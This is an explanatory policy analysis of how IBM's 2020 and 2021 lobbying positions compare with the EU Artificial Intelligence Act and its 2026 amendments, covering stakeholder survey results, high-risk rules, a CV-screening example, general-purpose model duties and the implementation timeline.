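They measured respondents' concern about AI and support for strict regulation on a scale from 1 ("not important at all") to 5 ("very important"). Concern was the average of six answers on dangers such as discrimination and threats to safety. Support was the average of six answers on mandatory requirements for training data, records, information, robustness, human oversight, and liability and safety. Because some respondents skipped questions, the estimates below use a little over 400 responses.

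| Group | Organisations in sample | Concern about AI | Support for mandatory requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Businesses and business associations | 201 | 3.92 | 4.18 |
| Academic and research institutions | 85 | 4.39 | 4.54 |
| NGOs and consumer organisations | 109 | 4.60 | 4.72 |
| Others, including trade unions and public authorities | 110 | 4.57 | 4.76 |

Businesses rated mandatory requirements about 0.4 to 0.6 points lower than the other groups did, but still above "important". Technology companies rated them 4.06 and other businesses 4.22, a difference that was not statistically significant. The gap between businesses and other respondents was wider in countries with stronger commercial AI sectors.

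Tallberg and colleagues conclude that every group supported some regulation and that businesses wanted it to be less strict. The scores do not measure how many uses each group wanted to regulate, because the six questions on requirements did not cover this. Belfield and colleagues, for example, rated all six requirements "very important" but wanted to limit them to high-risk uses. A company that supported precision regulation could likewise get the highest possible score.

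IBM could be in the sample even though its head office is in the United States, because Tallberg and colleagues included foreign companies that gave an EU location. The Japanese company Fujitsu, for example, gave Belgium. If IBM completed the questionnaire under its own name and gave its Brussels office, it would be among the 201 businesses. If it gave its American address, its response would be among the 119 that the researchers left out of their main analysis. They got very similar results when they included those responses.

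## How does the final AI Act compare with what IBM asked for?

The AI Act follows IBM's main idea that riskier uses of AI should face stricter rules. But it is stricter on most points than IBM's January 2020 paper proposed. It also regulates general-purpose AI models regardless of how they are used, which conflicts with IBM's approach.

### How the Act works

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) has four main sets of rules:

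- Prohibited practices. Article 5 bans social scoring, manipulation that causes significant harm, and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools except for medical or safety reasons. It also bans live remote biometric identification by police in public spaces, with exceptions such as looking for a missing person or preventing a terrorist attack.
- High-risk systems. Article 6 covers AI in products that already need an outside safety check under the laws in Annex I, such as many medical devices. It also covers the uses in Annex III, which fall into eight areas, including employment, education, essential services and policing.
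- Transparency. Under Article 50, people must be able to know that they are dealing with a chatbot, and companies must label deepfakes.
- General-purpose AI models. Chapter V sets duties for companies that develop models able to perform many different tasks.

The Act sets no new mandatory requirements for most other systems, such as spam filters, beyond a light duty on companies to support their staff's knowledge of AI. Voluntary codes of conduct replace the White Paper's proposed voluntary label.

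Before selling a high-risk system, a provider must manage the risks, check the quality of the data, write technical documentation, build in logging and human oversight, and complete a conformity assessment. For most Annex III uses, the provider carries out this assessment itself.

Annex III also lists the evaluation of people's creditworthiness as a high-risk use. The White Paper had left it unclear whether loan-scoring software would count as high-risk.

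### IBM's 2020 position and the Act

| IBM's position in January 2020 | What the Act does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Duties grow with risk | Sets different duties for fixed categories of use (Articles 5, 6 and 50) | Adopted |
| The use triggers the duties, not the sector | Lists particular uses within eight areas, and adds AI in certain regulated products (Article 6) | Partly adopted |
| Providers and owners have different duties | Divides duties between providers and deployers, with some for suppliers (Articles 16, 25 and 26) | Partly adopted |
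| Each company names a lead AI ethics official | Requires no such post, though providers of high-risk systems must set out who is responsible for what (Article 17) | Absent |
| Companies disclose the purpose of their AI | Requires instructions for deployers and notices for people affected (Articles 13, 26 and 50) | Adopted |
| Systems can explain significant decisions | Gives people a right to an explanation from the deployer for most Annex III uses (Article 86) | Partly adopted |
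| Companies test for bias, guided by voluntary standards | Makes checks for bias compulsory for high-risk systems (Article 10) | Partly adopted |
| Governments rely on recognised standards | Presumes that a system complies if it follows harmonised standards (Article 40) | Adopted |
| Certified companies get a liability safe harbour | Offers no protection against claims for damages | Absent |

IBM and the Act use "provider" for different companies. When a bank trains a vendor's general tool to score loans, IBM would call the vendor the provider and the bank the owner. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the Act's definitions with the latest changes. Under them, a provider develops an AI system and markets it or puts it into service under its own name, so the bank is both the provider and the deployer. The bank would have to do most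 of the compliance work under either the Act or IBM's proposal.

The Act requires companies to take the steps against bias that IBM wanted them to take, but lawmakers rejected IBM's view that companies could do this without new AI-specific requirements. Bitkom pointed out in 2020 that testing for discrimination may require sensitive personal data. Lawmakers later addressed this obstacle in the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the Act to let providers and deployers of any AI system process such data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias.

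The presumption in Article 40 is narrower than IBM's safe harbour because it only helps a company with its regulator. A rejected loan applicant can still sue a bank that followed every standard. The same limit applies in a regulatory sandbox, where companies try out systems under an authority's supervision. Under Article 57, companies that follow the agreed plan in good faith are protected from fines but are still liable for damage.

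The Act partly keeps IBM's idea of letting companies rate the risk of their own systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 6* page, a provider may conclude that its system poses no significant risk even if Annex III covers its use, for instance because the system performs only a narrow procedural task. The provider must register the system, document the assessment before sale and show it to authorities on request. Authorities can therefore check the provider's reasoning, which IBM's proposal did not ensure.

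### What became of IBM's 2021 requests?

IBM's comments on the April 2021 draft were much more specific than its 2020 paper. IBM supported the draft's risk-based approach and all of its prohibitions, but asked for changes to individual articles. Several of these changes directly concerned IBM's business, since many of its products are general-purpose tools that customers train with their own data.

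- Employment. IBM objected to classifying all human resources software as high-risk. The draft was narrower than that, covering uses such as recruitment, promotion, dismissal and monitoring. The final Act kept these uses in Annex III but added the exemption in Article 6(3) for systems that pose no significant risk, so IBM got part of what it wanted.
- Data. The draft required data to be "free of errors", which IBM called impossible. Article 10(3) now requires this only "to the best extent possible". IBM had suggested checking data for errors in line with industry standards, and that wording did not survive.
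- Human oversight. IBM argued that no developer can guarantee that a user will "fully understand" a system. Article 14 now refers to enabling people to "properly understand" its relevant capacities and limitations.
- Common specifications. These are technical rules that the Commission writes itself. IBM wanted the Commission to request a standard first and step in only if the result was inadequate. Article 41 does require a request first, but it also lets the Commission act if standards bodies refuse the request or miss the deadline.
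- Source code. IBM wanted to delete the authorities' power to demand it. Article 74 keeps the power but limits it to cases where access is necessary and other checks have been exhausted or proved insufficient.
- Definition of AI. IBM complained that the draft could cover ordinary software such as a GPS system. The final definition drops the draft's list of techniques and depends on whether a system infers how to produce its outputs, which excludes some simple software but leaves a blurred boundary.

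IBM's most important request for its own business was a statement that suppliers of software tools and pre-trained models are not providers. The Act contains no such general exclusion. Under *Article 25*, a customer that makes a system high-risk by changing its purpose becomes the provider, much as IBM had proposed. But a company that supplies tools, components or models for a high-risk system must agree in writing with the provider on the information, technical access and other help it will give. This requirement does not apply to free and open-source tools, except general-purpose AI models.

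The 2026 amendments made the original provider's duties more explicit. The original provider must give the new provider adequate documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and allow technical access for testing. It can avoid these duties by clearly specifying that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one, but that option is of little use to a vendor that wants banks and hospitals as customers.

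IBM also warned in 2021 that real supply chains are more fluid than the draft's categories. CERRE, a Brussels think tank, makes a similar criticism of the final Act in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026). Teichmann's *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (2026) separates foundation model providers, fine-tuners, integrators and deployers. Neither IBM's two roles from 2020 nor the Act's main division between provider and deployer captures all four.

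### A tool that screens CVs

Suppose a retailer receives 400 applications for a job. Software ranks them, and a recruiter reads only the top 20.

This tool would have been high-risk under the White Paper regardless of the retailer's sector, because recruitment was one of the exceptions to its two-part test.

IBM's 2020 test would probably give the same result. Losing a job opportunity is a serious harm, and the software has in effect decided the outcome for the other 380 applicants. But if the recruiter read all 400 applications and used the ranking as a second opinion, the retailer could argue for a lower rating, because IBM's test included human involvement and reliance on the system as factors.

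That argument would probably fail under the Act. Annex III covers systems that filter job applications or evaluate candidates, as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains. The exemption in Article 6(3) never applies to a system that profiles people, which means automatically processing their personal data to evaluate them. Ranking applicants by their CVs almost certainly counts as profiling. The European Commission's *Employment* page gives an automated job-matching and ranking tool as an example of a high-risk system, and the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 also classify CV filters as high-risk. McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight* notes that having a human in the loop does not by itself change the classification.

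Software that only puts every CV into the same layout would probably not count as high-risk, because it performs a narrow procedural task and doesn't evaluate anyone. The distinction between employment uses that IBM requested in 2021 therefore matters for simple tools like this, but not for the ranking software.

If the retailer bought the ranking tool ready-made, the vendor would be the provider and would have to complete the conformity assessment. The retailer, as deployer, would have to assign competent people to oversee the tool, keep its logs for at least six months and tell applicants that it uses the tool. A rejected applicant could ask about the tool's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. If the retailer built the tool itself from a general toolkit, it would also have the provider's duties.

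### Why does the Act regulate models?

The final Act departs most from IBM's position in Chapter V, which sets duties for companies that develop general-purpose AI models. The 2021 draft had no separate rules for these models, and IBM praised it for regulating specific uses of AI and "not the AI technology itself". The Parliament and the Council added the duties during the negotiations that followed OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

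Under Article 53, these companies must document their models, inform businesses that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Article 55 adds duties for developers of models that pose "systemic risk", meaning large-scale risks from the most capable models. They must evaluate the models, including by trying to provoke unwanted behaviour, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. All these duties apply regardless of what customers use the model for.

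While the EU was negotiating the Act, IBM kept to its principle, at least in the United States. In May 2023 its chief privacy officer told the US Senate that AI is "just a tool" (Montgomery, 2023). She compared it to a wrench, which can help build a desk or an airplane, even though the rules for those products are very different. Her testimony was about American law, so it doesn't show what IBM asked EU negotiators to do about Chapter V.

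The comparison works better for simple tools than for large models. An aircraft maker can inspect a wrench, but a company that builds a hiring tool on someone else's model usually can't inspect the training data or remove a dangerous ability from the model. Only the developer can do that. IBM argued in 2020 that responsibility should depend on who can better prevent harm, and that principle supports at least some duties for model developers.

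A better objection to Chapter V is that the amount of computation is only a rough measure of danger. A small model can do harm if someone misuses it, and developers keep finding ways to train more capable models with the same amount of computation. The Commission can adjust the threshold and designate models below it, but this helps only if it notices the risk in time.

Chapter V is probably less demanding for IBM than for the largest AI developers. *EU AI Act* (Friedrich, 2025), a set of slides from September 2025 by an IBM executive who works on technical standards, describes the company's Granite models as open-source, with up to 34 billion parameters. By the usual estimate of six calculations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word), a model of that size would have to be trained on about 49 trillion tokens to reach the systemic-risk threshold, so the Granite models in the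 slides were probably below it. The Act also exempts open-source models without systemic risk from some of its documentation duties, but not from its duties on copyright and training content.

### Where do things stand in December 2026?

The high-risk rules, which cover most of the subjects in IBM's 2020 paper, do not apply yet. The Commission proposed to delay them in the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), which it published on 19 November 2025. The Parliament and the Council agreed to a delay, and the amending law entered into force on 27 July 2026. The law firm Cooley sets out the resulting timetable:

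- Since 2 February 2025, the original prohibitions have applied.
- Since 2 August 2025, developers of general-purpose AI models have had duties under Chapter V.
- Since 2 August 2026, the transparency duties have applied, although systems already on the market had until 2 December to start marking AI-generated content.
- Since 2 December 2026, the Act has also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent.
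- From 2 December 2027, the high-risk rules will apply to Annex III uses such as recruitment and credit scoring. The original date was 2 August 2026.
- From 2 August 2028, they will apply to AI in products under Annex I, a year later than first planned.

The amending law lists late standards and late preparation by national authorities and assessment bodies among the reasons for the delay. IBM had predicted both problems in 2021, when it argued that 24 months would be too short to prepare standards and train assessors. The new date for Annex III uses is 40 months after the Act entered into force.

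The Commission has been able to enforce Chapter V through its AI Office since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model, restrict its sale and require the developer to reduce risks. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 2026 amendments made the AI Office the sole supervisor of systems whose developer also made the underlying model, except in sectors such as finance and policing. An IBM product built on Granite could therefore come under the AI Office.

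IBM has publicly supported the Act since its adoption. When the Parliament approved it in March 2024, IBM (2024) issued a press release praising its risk-based approach without mentioning the rules for models. The release also promoted watsonx.governance, an IBM product that helps companies comply with AI laws. IBM can now sell tools for complying with rules stricter than those it had proposed, so its support for the Act is poor evidence that it got the law it wanted.

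IBM's September 2024 policy agenda, *Open, Collaborative, Competitive*, asked the EU to make the Act work in practice and avoid further regulation. It still favoured rules for particular uses and wanted lawmakers to recognise that companies selling to businesses pose different problems from those selling to consumers. It also asked the EU to lead in international standards bodies instead of encouraging new common specifications, which IBM had accepted as a fallback in 2021.

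Friedrich, an IBM expert, reported in 2025 that the company was an early signatory of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can use to demonstrate compliance until standards are ready. In 2020 IBM had presented standards as the alternative to cumbersome regulation, but Friedrich described those being drafted for high-risk systems as an obstacle to compliance. He warned that many drafts were too complex for industry to implement and that some might arrive late.

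### Did IBM influence the Act?

The similarities between the Act and IBM's paper are weak evidence that IBM influenced the Act. IBM had access through its seat on the Commission's expert group, but the idea of regulating by risk was already in the leaked draft of the White Paper and in the German proposal for five levels of regulation. Many other respondents also supported it.

The detailed requests from 2021 are a better test of IBM's influence, because general agreement about risk can't explain a change to a particular article. Article 41 comes closest to what IBM proposed, but any company that helps write standards had reason to want the same thing. The change to "free of errors" can be explained without lobbying, since no large data set could have met the original requirement.

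IBM had less success with its more distinctive ideas. The Act has no liability safe harbour, compulsory ethics official or general exclusion for suppliers of pre-trained models. Fortune (2020) reported that IBM's initiative sought rules stricter than industry might write alone but less strict than governments might impose. The EU chose stricter rules than IBM had proposed for bias testing, checks before sale and general-purpose AI models. IBM may have helped to soften some of the details, but showing this would require drafts or meeting records that link the changes to its requests.
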